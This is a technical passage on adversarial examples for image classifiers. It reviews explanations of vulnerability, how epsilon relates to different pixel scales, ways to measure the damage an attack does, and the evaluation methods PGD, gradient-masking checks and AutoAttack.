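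If the boundary-tilting explanation is right, attacks should move images in directions in which real images hardly vary, and removing the tilt should bring attacked images closer to real ones. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that training a network on stronger attacks brings its adversarial examples closer to the range of real images, and conjectures that such training removes the tilt. The result fits this conjecture but is indirect evidence for it, because nobody measured the boundary's angle.

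### Tracing the line from an image to its attacked version

Researchers can test the assumption of linearity exactly in a ReLU network. As long as no unit's input crosses zero, the network computes one fixed linear formula, with a constant input gradient. The formula changes when a unit switches on or off, so the image space divides into many regions, each with its own formula.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute every point where a straight line crosses from one of a network's linear regions into another. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, so the network was not linear over the whole step. In ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The middle half of these ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the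 network was often but not always less linear in the FGSM direction than in the random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that having many regions would matter little to the linear explanation if the regions' formulas were nearly the same. They therefore compared the gradient in each region with the gradient at the original image, giving longer stretches of the line more weight. On average, the gradients differed by over 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

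They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along the lines they tested. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", since the more resistant networks were more linear. The result is compatible with the arithmetic of εmn, because a network's gradient can be both steady and small.

### Why a poor approximation can still flip a label

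FGSM works on many networks even though the starting gradient describes the rest of the line badly. Part of the reason is that only one slope matters, the slope along the line itself. Let $s_i$ be the sign that FGSM chose for pixel value $i$, and let $\bar g_i$ be the loss's slope for that value, averaged over the whole line. Ignoring clipping, the change in the loss is exactly

$$\Delta J = \varepsilon\sum_i s_i\,\bar g_i.$$

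The linear formula uses each pixel's slope at the original image instead of its average slope along the step. The step still raises the loss if the chosen signs match the signs of the average slopes more often than not, with steeper slopes counting more. The gradient can change a great deal along the step in ways that cancel out when the effects of all the pixels are added together.

This tolerance is large because images have many pixels. If only 60% of the signs match the averaged slopes and all the slopes are equal in size, the perturbation has a fifth of the effect it would have if every sign matched. That is still 5.6 times the typical effect of random signs for a 784-pixel digit, and 78 times for a 224×224 colour photograph.

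The label flips once the swing against the correct class exceeds its lead, even if the linear formula predicts the size of that swing poorly. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits and the formula predicts a swing of 8 against it. If the gradient changes along the way and the actual swing is only 3, the label still flips. So although Sotoudeh and Thakur's results rule out a network that is linear over the whole step, they are compatible with the argument that many small effects in roughly the same direction add up.

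This arithmetic doesn't explain why networks give weight to patterns that people cannot see, or why different networks respond to the same ones. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that deep networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. When a deep network and a simple linear one both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network. This supports the idea that the networks share a linear component, but doesn't show what they have learned in common.

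### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the faint patterns are real clues to the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

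It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards anything that improves accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment with training images that look mislabelled. The researchers took an image, say of a frog, picked another class at random, say truck, and changed the image slightly until a trained network classified it as a truck. They then labelled it "truck", although a person would still see a frog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary images with correct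 labels. It classified them well. The perturbations were the only link between the images and their new labels, so those towards "truck" must have contained patterns that also occur in real trucks.

This result distinguishes the fragile-feature account from the linear explanation, which describes how small effects add up but leaves open whether the added pattern is useful for classifying clean images. If attacks work by changing predictive features, the pattern must be useful. The fragile-feature account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features.

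Two recent papers confirm the effect. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and reported 62.0% accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%. In a harder version, each class received the next class's label, so any network that relied on visible shapes would learn the wrong answers, but accuracy was still 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on fragile features scored 59.24% on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, against 50%. All the medical images measured 32×32 pixels, so the result may not carry over to full-size scans.

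However, some attacks don't rely on fragile features. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial images that fooled one network but not four others, which differed only in their random starting weights. In two versions of the experiment, networks trained on these images scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary test images, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for these bugs, and claimed only that fragile features are one sufficient cause of adversarial images.

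Crawford and colleagues found that the share of successful attacks that were bugs fell as ε grew. They counted an attack as a bug when it barely changed the combined output of the four other networks. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks at ε = 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. They used a 100-step targeted attack, so the shares for FGSM may differ. Their results suggest that a very small perturbation is more likely to exploit one network's quirks, while a larger one can exploit patterns that many networks share.

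Another objection, from a 2023 argument cited in *Natural Jammers* (2026), is that fragile features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where a network learns from labelled examples. If so, they are real regularities in the data, but useful mainly for matching labels.

### Features that share directions

Under the superposition hypothesis, the weakness comes from how a network stores information. A layer may have to represent more features than it has activations. It can do this by giving the features overlapping directions, but then a change in one feature also changes the measured values of others. This usually works because only a few features are present in any one image.

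Suppose a network must choose among four classes but can store only two numbers. It stores the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 2, and the evidence for class 3 minus the evidence for class 4. If the evidence for the four classes is 0.6, 0, 0.5 and 0, the stored numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly picks class 1. If an attacker adds 0.2 to the evidence for class 2, the stored numbers become 0.4 and 0.5, and the network picks class 3, even though class 1 still has the most evidence and the evidence for class 3 hasn't changed. A network that could store all four values would still pick class 1.

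Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using small networks of this kind with up to 90 classes and 30 stored numbers. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between the feature directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The two had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0. When the network had as many stored numbers as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

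The same experiments explain how an attack made for one network can transfer to another. Networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs varied independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Only the superposition account predicts that the overlaps in a network's last layer should show which unrelated classes an attack will also disturb. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the logit for ship and lowered the one for horse. They compared the predicted and actual effects on these unrelated classes in transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent its ten classes with two numbers, but 0.16 when it could use ten numbers.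 The evidence is therefore strongest for heavily compressed networks, though the two-number network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is a sufficient but not a necessary cause of vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause. In their small networks, which stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition made a one-step gradient attack more damaging, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, they found only indirect evidence of the second effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, and found that it worked better on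 attack-resistant networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but nobody has yet changed the amount of superposition in a full-size network and measured the effect on its resistance.

They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active, expecting attacks to activate more of them. FGSM raised the average from 36 to 46 after the first convolution of ResNet-18, but only from 126 to 128 in the last stage. PGD raised the last-stage average to 351. In the late layers, the interference that Gorton and Lewis describe is therefore clear for PGD, which takes repeated steps, but barely visible for the single-step FGSM.

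The fragile-feature and superposition explanations partly overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the experiment with mislabelled images, because the perturbation would contain overlapping traces of useful features. But Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the data, while in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features.

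Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. At ε = 8/255, the resistant network classified 61.6% of attacked images correctly, while the new network classified 2.0% correctly. Most of the successful attacks on the new network at this ε changed predictive features and did not depend on bugs. The new network had learned fragile features from images meant to exclude them, which suggests that fragility depends on how a network processes an image as well as on what the image contains.

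## Choosing epsilon and measuring the damage

An FGSM result is hard to interpret without both ε and the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of one step, too small for an ordinary image file to store, but if they run from 0 to 1, it is 25.5 of those steps, which a person can easily see in a photograph.

### One perturbation on four pixel scales

A change of $s$ steps on the 0–255 scale becomes $s/255$ on the 0–1 scale and $s/127.5$ on the −1 to 1 scale. On standardised pixels, which are divided by the training set's standard deviation σ, it becomes $s/(255\sigma)$. The last column below uses σ = 0.225, which is typical of ImageNet's colour channels.

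| 0–255 pixels | 0–1 pixels | −1 to 1 pixels | Standardised pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 63.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.11 |

Standardised pixels need the most care because σ differs between datasets and slightly between colour channels. It is safest to convert every ε to steps out of 255 before comparing two experiments.

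In the best-known FGSM results, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for the panda, each on a different scale. The MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Raw CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, so if the preprocessing only stretched the values, 0.1 is about 13 steps. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, as some preprocessing does, no single number of steps corresponds to ε. For the panda, 0.007 was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion, or about one step.

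The attack changed pixel values by about four-fifths of their standard deviation in the digits, a fifth in the CIFAR-10 images and less than a fiftieth in the panda image.

### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked three classifiers. Two were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and the third was a linear classifier with a softmax output.

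| Classifier | Images | ε as printed | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The linear classifier made more mistakes than the maxout network on the same digits, but with less confidence, so error and confidence should be reported separately. Combining networks gave little protection, as the error rate was still 91.1% when Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks and attacked the whole group. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since few people still use maxout networks and 64 steps is a very large perturbation by later standards.

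The panda is a single image, chosen as a demonstration. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the attacked version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The probability of "panda" therefore fell to at most 0.7%, which raised the loss from 0.55 to at least 4.96. The figure also shows that GoogLeNet labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence. So the attack did not lay a faint picture of a gibbon over the panda, or at least not one that GoogLeNet could recognise by itself.

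Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the attack changed the 32-bit numbers that entered the network, but by too little to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. This does not quite fit the original description, because rounding would not erase a shift of a whole 8-bit step. If Goodfellow is right, the published "gibbon" image is identical to the original panda image, and GoogLeNet should classify it as "panda".

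### Why error on ImageNet barely rises with epsilon

On ImageNet, FGSM does most of its damage at very small ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an error rate under attack of about 63–69% for every ε from 2 to 32 steps. The accuracy of one of the paper's ordinarily trained Inception v3 networks fell 36 percentage points, from 76.8% on clean images to 40.7% at 2 steps, and only another 4 points, to 36.7%, at 16 steps.

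Most images that survive a perturbation of 2 steps also survive one of 16. If the loss were linear over these distances, the larger perturbation would shift the logits eight times as far, and few of these images would survive it. But FGSM computes its direction once, from the gradient at the original image, and by 16 steps that gradient is a poor guide to where the loss still rises. Attacks that recompute the gradient as they go can fool the network on nearly all the surviving images within the same limit.

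Increasing ε can raise the classifier's accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues took a single step towards the least likely class, accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. An image that is misclassified at one ε can therefore be classified correctly at a larger one, and an average over many images hides such cases.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ε from 2 to 128. Accuracy stayed roughly constant up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128. They attribute the later decline to the noise itself, which at that size makes the images unrecognisable to people too. Errors on such images are therefore poor evidence that the attack fools the classifier.

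### A procedure for measuring the damage

The test should start from correctly labelled images and use the same ones at every ε. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new random sample of 102 images for each setting in their experiments with printed pictures, and the same network's clean accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the four FGSM samples. Differences that large would hide the effect of ε, which is only a few points on this network. With a flip rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 102 images and 1.6 points for 1,000.

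The values of ε should be closest together where the accuracy curve is steepest. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, then increases ε by 0.05 at a time up to 0.3. Those values suit digits, but the first nonzero one is already more than 3 pixel steps (each 1/255 on the 0–1 scale), and by then Inception v3 has lost most of the accuracy it will lose. For photographs, a better series is 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, with pixel values kept as decimals to allow the half step. Including zero also tests the code, because the attacked images must then equal the originals and every predicted label must stay the same.

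Researchers summarise the damage in several ways, and the same run can look mild or severe depending on the measure. The Inception v3 network above scored 76.8% on clean images and 37.9% at 8 steps. Its error rate under attack is 62.1%, but it already misclassified 23.2% of the clean images. Its accuracy fell by 38.9 points. The flip rate divides the number of images that went from right to wrong by the number that were right at the start, which gives about 51%, or more if the attack also corrected some mistakes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first label was correct. Clean accuracy and the flip rate are the most informative pair because they separate the classifier's ordinary mistakes from those the attack caused.

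For each image, the probability of the correct class before and after the attack is also worth recording, along with the confidence in the new label if there is one. Probabilities close to 1 hardly change, so the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes is often a better measure of the attack's effect.

The same steps then apply to the random-sign control at every ε. Once the control also flips many labels, ε is too large for the gradient's direction alone to explain the damage. Repeating the control with several random draws shows how much its results vary.

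### What people can see

People can notice a perturbation and still name the object. In MNIST digits attacked at ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, the speckle is obvious, but the digit stays distinct from the background. The original images are almost entirely black and white, and under the attack a white pixel falls no lower than 0.75 and a black one rises no higher than 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues use this contrast to justify their choice of ε, and note that people read the attacked digits without difficulty.

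Photographs have no such gap. In fur, sky and skin, neighbouring pixels often differ by only a few steps, so a change of 64 steps up or down hides those differences. A limit of 0.25 is therefore defensible for digits but poor for photographs.

In experiments, people began to notice perturbations in photographs at sizes somewhere between a few steps and about 16. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and attacked images and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) through 2 (perceptible but not annoying) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). Average ratings stayed below 2 for ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but noticed those of roughly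 4 to 8 steps at a "semi-consistent rate".

Kurakin and colleagues were more lenient, capping the change at 16 steps in most of their experiments. They reasoned that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all, but didn't test this on a panel of viewers. The disagreement may come partly from viewing conditions, since a difference is easier to spot when the original is next to the attacked image.

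The visibility of a given ε also depends on the attack. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimates from sample images that a gradient-sign perturbation becomes visible at a max norm of about 15 steps, while an L-BFGS perturbation can reach about 100 before it becomes visible. The limit is higher for L-BFGS because it makes its largest changes at only a few pixels.

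Image-quality scores are an easy substitute for human judges. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared change, and a higher score means a smaller change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and texture in small windows, and gives 1 for identical images. But neither replaces a test with people. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) found that a score derived from SSIM mostly followed the average size of the perturbation and did not capture what people noticed.

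PSNR is more useful as a check on ε. If FGSM moves every value by ε on the 0–1 scale, the PSNR is $20\log_{10}(1/\varepsilon)$, or 20 decibels for ε = 0.1, and clipping can only raise it. Podder and Ghosh attacked four datasets at ε = 0.1 in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their PSNR of 22.27 for MNIST fits that ε if clipping left about 40% of the pixels unchanged. Their scores of 18.60 for CIFAR-10, 8.99 for CIFAR-100 and 4.28 for Fashion MNIST are too low. A PSNR of 4.28 would require typical changes of 0.61, so either the attack or the measurement must have used a different pixel scale.

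For comparing heatmaps or activations on photographs, 1 to 8 steps is a sensible range. It covers most of FGSM's effect on an ordinary ImageNet classifier and adds little visible noise that could itself disturb the heatmap. Higher values make sense for other purposes. Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed their attacked images, which undid 61% of the successful attacks at 2 steps but only 12.5% at 16. A limit of 16 is also common for transfer attacks, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which applies it to both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

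### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) runs FGSM on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a convolutional ResNet-56 and a vision transformer.

| ε (steps out of 255) | ResNet-56 accuracy | Vision transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.37% | 97.28% |
| 8 | 50.72% | 22.58% |
| 16 | 41.54% | 15.98% |
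| 32 | 32.60% | 13.24% |
| 64 | 20.90% | 12.67% |

Both curves drop steeply and then level off, as on ImageNet, although ResNet-56 keeps losing accuracy for longer. The transformer was more accurate on clean images but far less accurate under attack. This doesn't show that transformers are more fragile in general, because the two networks received different inputs. The transformer's perturbations had 150,528 entries, which means its 32×32 images had been enlarged to 224×224. This let the attacker alter 49 times as many values and add finer detail than the original images could hold.

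A second comparison may point the other way. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), FGSM lowered the accuracy of the convolutional ResNet-50 from 80.10% to 52.46%. Two vision transformers did slightly worse, falling from 80.00% to 46.78% and from 78.83% to 48.21%, while the smaller convolutional ResNet-18 fell from 67.28% to 15.45%. However, the PSNR of the FGSM images was about 14, which corresponds to a perturbation of at least 48 steps if the score and the images used the same scale. A perturbation that large is plainly visible, and noise alone may account for some of the errors. This evidence doesn't settle whether a transformer resists FGSM better than a convolutional network of similar accuracy.

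The same confusion about size affects how people describe their results. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that FGSM at ε = 0.1 cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.48% to 17.09%, and concludes that "even minimal perturbations break the model". On the 0–1 scale, that ε is 25.5 steps, well above the level that people in the pose-estimation study found annoying.

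Colour images need a smaller ε. Mehra, Thakar and Tokekar, in *Adversarial Training Using FGSM Attack for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that an ε of 0.01, or 2.55 steps, reduced a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 50%. But the large ε that a person tolerates on a digit doesn't show how much a classifier can tolerate. Korotkova and Katrutsa's linear classifier for MNIST scored 92.68% on clean digits, 16.62% at ε = 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1. Testing this classifier only at 0.25 would not show how its accuracy fell at these smaller values.

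### FGSM against an attack based on SHAP values

*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, January 2026) compares FGSM with its own attack, which uses SHAP values. A SHAP value estimates how much one pixel value contributed to the classifier's output by averaging the effect of including it over many combinations of the other pixels. The attack selects pixel values with large positive or negative contributions that are also near the dark or bright end of the range. It then moves each one by ε times the size of its SHAP value.

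| Images | FGSM: ε | FGSM: misclassified | SHAP attack: ε | SHAP attack: misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.2 | 52% | 50 | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.01 | 98% | 80 | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 34% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Human faces | 0.2 | 69% | 60 | 98% |

The SHAP attack outperformed FGSM on three of the four datasets, and Mollard and colleagues conclude that it causes misclassification more reliably. They suggest that uninformative gradients weakened FGSM, which is plausible for classifiers with accuracies of 97% or more. They also observed that FGSM sometimes raised the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

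But the budgets were not comparable by any reported measure. FGSM's ε limits the change to each pixel, while the SHAP attack's ε multiplies the SHAP value, which varies from pixel to pixel and from model to model. At the starting value that Mollard and colleagues recommend, a pixel that only just qualifies for the attack changes by 0.1, and one with a SHAP value five times as large changes by 0.5. They matched the two attacks by looking at the images, and report no max norm, Euclidean length or image-quality score for either. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the ε of 0.2 that they call imperceptible for the animal faces would be perceptible, because it equals 51 steps, more than three times the estimated threshold for a gradient-sign perturbation.

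They also leave some doubt about which version of FGSM they ran. They attribute the method to Kurakin and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples in the physical world, which describes both a single-step and a repeated version, and they don't say how many steps they used.

A fairer comparison would vary the strength of both attacks. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) runs each attack at many settings and plots the fooling rate against average SSIM and PSNR, so readers can compare attacks at equal image quality. Even then, the choice of score could decide the winner, because an attack that concentrates its changes on a few pixels looks better by average squared change than by max norm. The SHAP attack fooled this classifier more often at the settings chosen (73% versus 52%), but that doesn't show that it did so with a smaller or less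 visible change.

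## When the one-step attack fails

The attack can change each pixel by at most ε, so the allowed images form a box around the original. FGSM tries one corner of this box, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners for a 28×28 digit. A network is robust on an image only if it labels every image in the box correctly. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better search may lower that limit.

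FGSM can fail to find a misclassified image within the allowed perturbation range, even when one exists. This can happen because the loss surface is curved, the gradient is almost zero, or a defence has made the gradient useless.

### When the loss curves inside the box

Suppose the attacker changes two pixel values by *a* and *b*, measured as fractions of ε, and the loss rises by

$$2a + b - 2ab.$$

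At the original image the slopes are 2 and 1, so FGSM raises both values by the full ε and the loss rises by 1. Raising the first value and lowering the second would have raised the loss by 3. The slope for the second value is 1 − 2*a*, which turns negative once the first value has moved more than halfway. FGSM doesn't account for this change because it computes the gradient only once.

Accuracy that flattens or rises as ε grows, as Inception v3's did between 2 and 32 pixel steps, indicates curvature of the loss. A direct check is to recompute the gradient at the attacked image and count how many of its signs have changed.

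Another cheap check starts with a random step. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the formula as

$$x' = x_r + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_r, y)\big), \qquad x_r = x + \alpha s,$$

where *s* is a list of random signs and α is smaller than ε. With α at half of ε, a pixel value whose random sign opposes its gradient sign ends up back where it started, which happens to about half of them. This variant should be weaker than FGSM if the gradient at the original image is a good guide. Yet Wiyatno and colleagues report that it fooled two Inception networks trained on attacked images more often than plain FGSM did. The gradient at the original images must have been pointing the wrong way.

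### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Put any value that has left the box back on its edge, and clip to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then classify the result.

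Step 3 is the projection. Under a max-norm limit, it only requires clipping each value separately. As a formula,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where Π stands for the projection. In the two-pixel example, starting from the original image with α = 0.4ε, PGD proceeds as follows.

| Step | *a* | *b* | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
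| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.4 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.8 | 2.80 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | 3.00 |

At step 3 the first value would have reached 1.2, so the projection returns it to 1. The second value reverses direction after step 2, and PGD ends at the best corner. PGD can do worse from a different start. If it starts at *a* = −0.8 and *b* = 0.8, it moves once to *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 1, where the rise is only 1. It then stops because the first slope is zero and the second value is already at its limit. Testers therefore run PGD from several random starts and keep the most damaging result for each image.

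Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test. For CIFAR-10 they set ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and took steps of 2. Seven such steps cover 14 of the 16 units from one side of the box to the other. For MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. They attacked networks that they had trained to resist PGD:

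| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Short PGD (7 steps for CIFAR-10, 40 for MNIST) | 50.0% | 93.2% |
| Long PGD (20 steps for CIFAR-10, 100 for MNIST with 20 starts) | 45.8% | 89.3% |

FGSM produced an error rate of 4.4% on the MNIST network, less than half the 10.7% from the longest PGD run. The last row also shows why a tester should keep adding steps and starts until accuracy stops falling, rather than fix the number of steps in advance.

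Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a small step along that gradient would not have led towards them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the similar losses that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture holds up fairly well for their own networks but badly for some others.

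### When the network is too confident

PGD follows the same loss gradient as FGSM, so it fails too if that gradient vanishes. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every term in the gradient has a factor close to zero. Computer arithmetic can then round the whole gradient to zero, as it did with defensive distillation.

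A defence can produce this effect without changing any label. Logits of 9, 6 and 3 give the first class a probability of 0.95. Multiplying them by 100 doesn't change the ranking but makes that probability 1 to within machine precision. The signs are near-certain predictions and a large share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. One check is to divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss, and see whether the attack starts to work. Croce and Hein applied this check to a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD became much more effective (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

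They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals −0.5 before and after the multiplication. Against the same CIFAR-10 defence, an improved version of PGD left 79.67% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 44.50% when it used DLR with five restarts. Another defence dropped from 89.48% to 0.49%. A large disagreement between two losses is itself good evidence that the higher accuracy is false.

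A saliency map uses the gradient of a logit, so it can look normal on a network whose loss gradient has vanished.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that masking can make an attack fail without reducing the number of perturbations that would work. An attacker who finds these perturbations another way, such as by transferring them from another network, will still succeed.

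*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this, and a way around each.

Some defences include an operation with no usable slope. If a defence rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope of the rounding operation is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the classifier's output but treat it during backpropagation as if it returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

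Other defences change the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one run may not work for the next. The attacker solves this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long repeated calculation, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that backpropagation can skip the repeated part.

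Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on gradients of this kind. The new attacks completely broke six of these and partially broke the seventh, within the limits set by each defence's designers.

The warning signs take little extra work to check:

| Test | Sign of masking |
|---|---|
| Run FGSM and PGD at the same ε | FGSM fools the network more often |
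| Attack with images made on another network | They do more damage than the network's own gradient |
| Try many random points in the box | Some get wrong labels where PGD found none |
| Raise ε in a PGD attack | Success barely increases |
| Allow a very large ε | Accuracy stays well above zero |

For the last test, ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is enough, because it lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this test, in which accuracy should reach 0%. The test with rising ε needs PGD, because FGSM's success can level off even on an ordinary network without gradient masking.

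A network can pass some of these tests and still be vulnerable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks built entirely from differentiable operations, with a denoising stage in front. They kept about 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, but other attacks could break them completely.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

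- PGD with cross-entropy, using a step size that adjusts itself. The step starts at 2ε and halves when progress slows, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search with a DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

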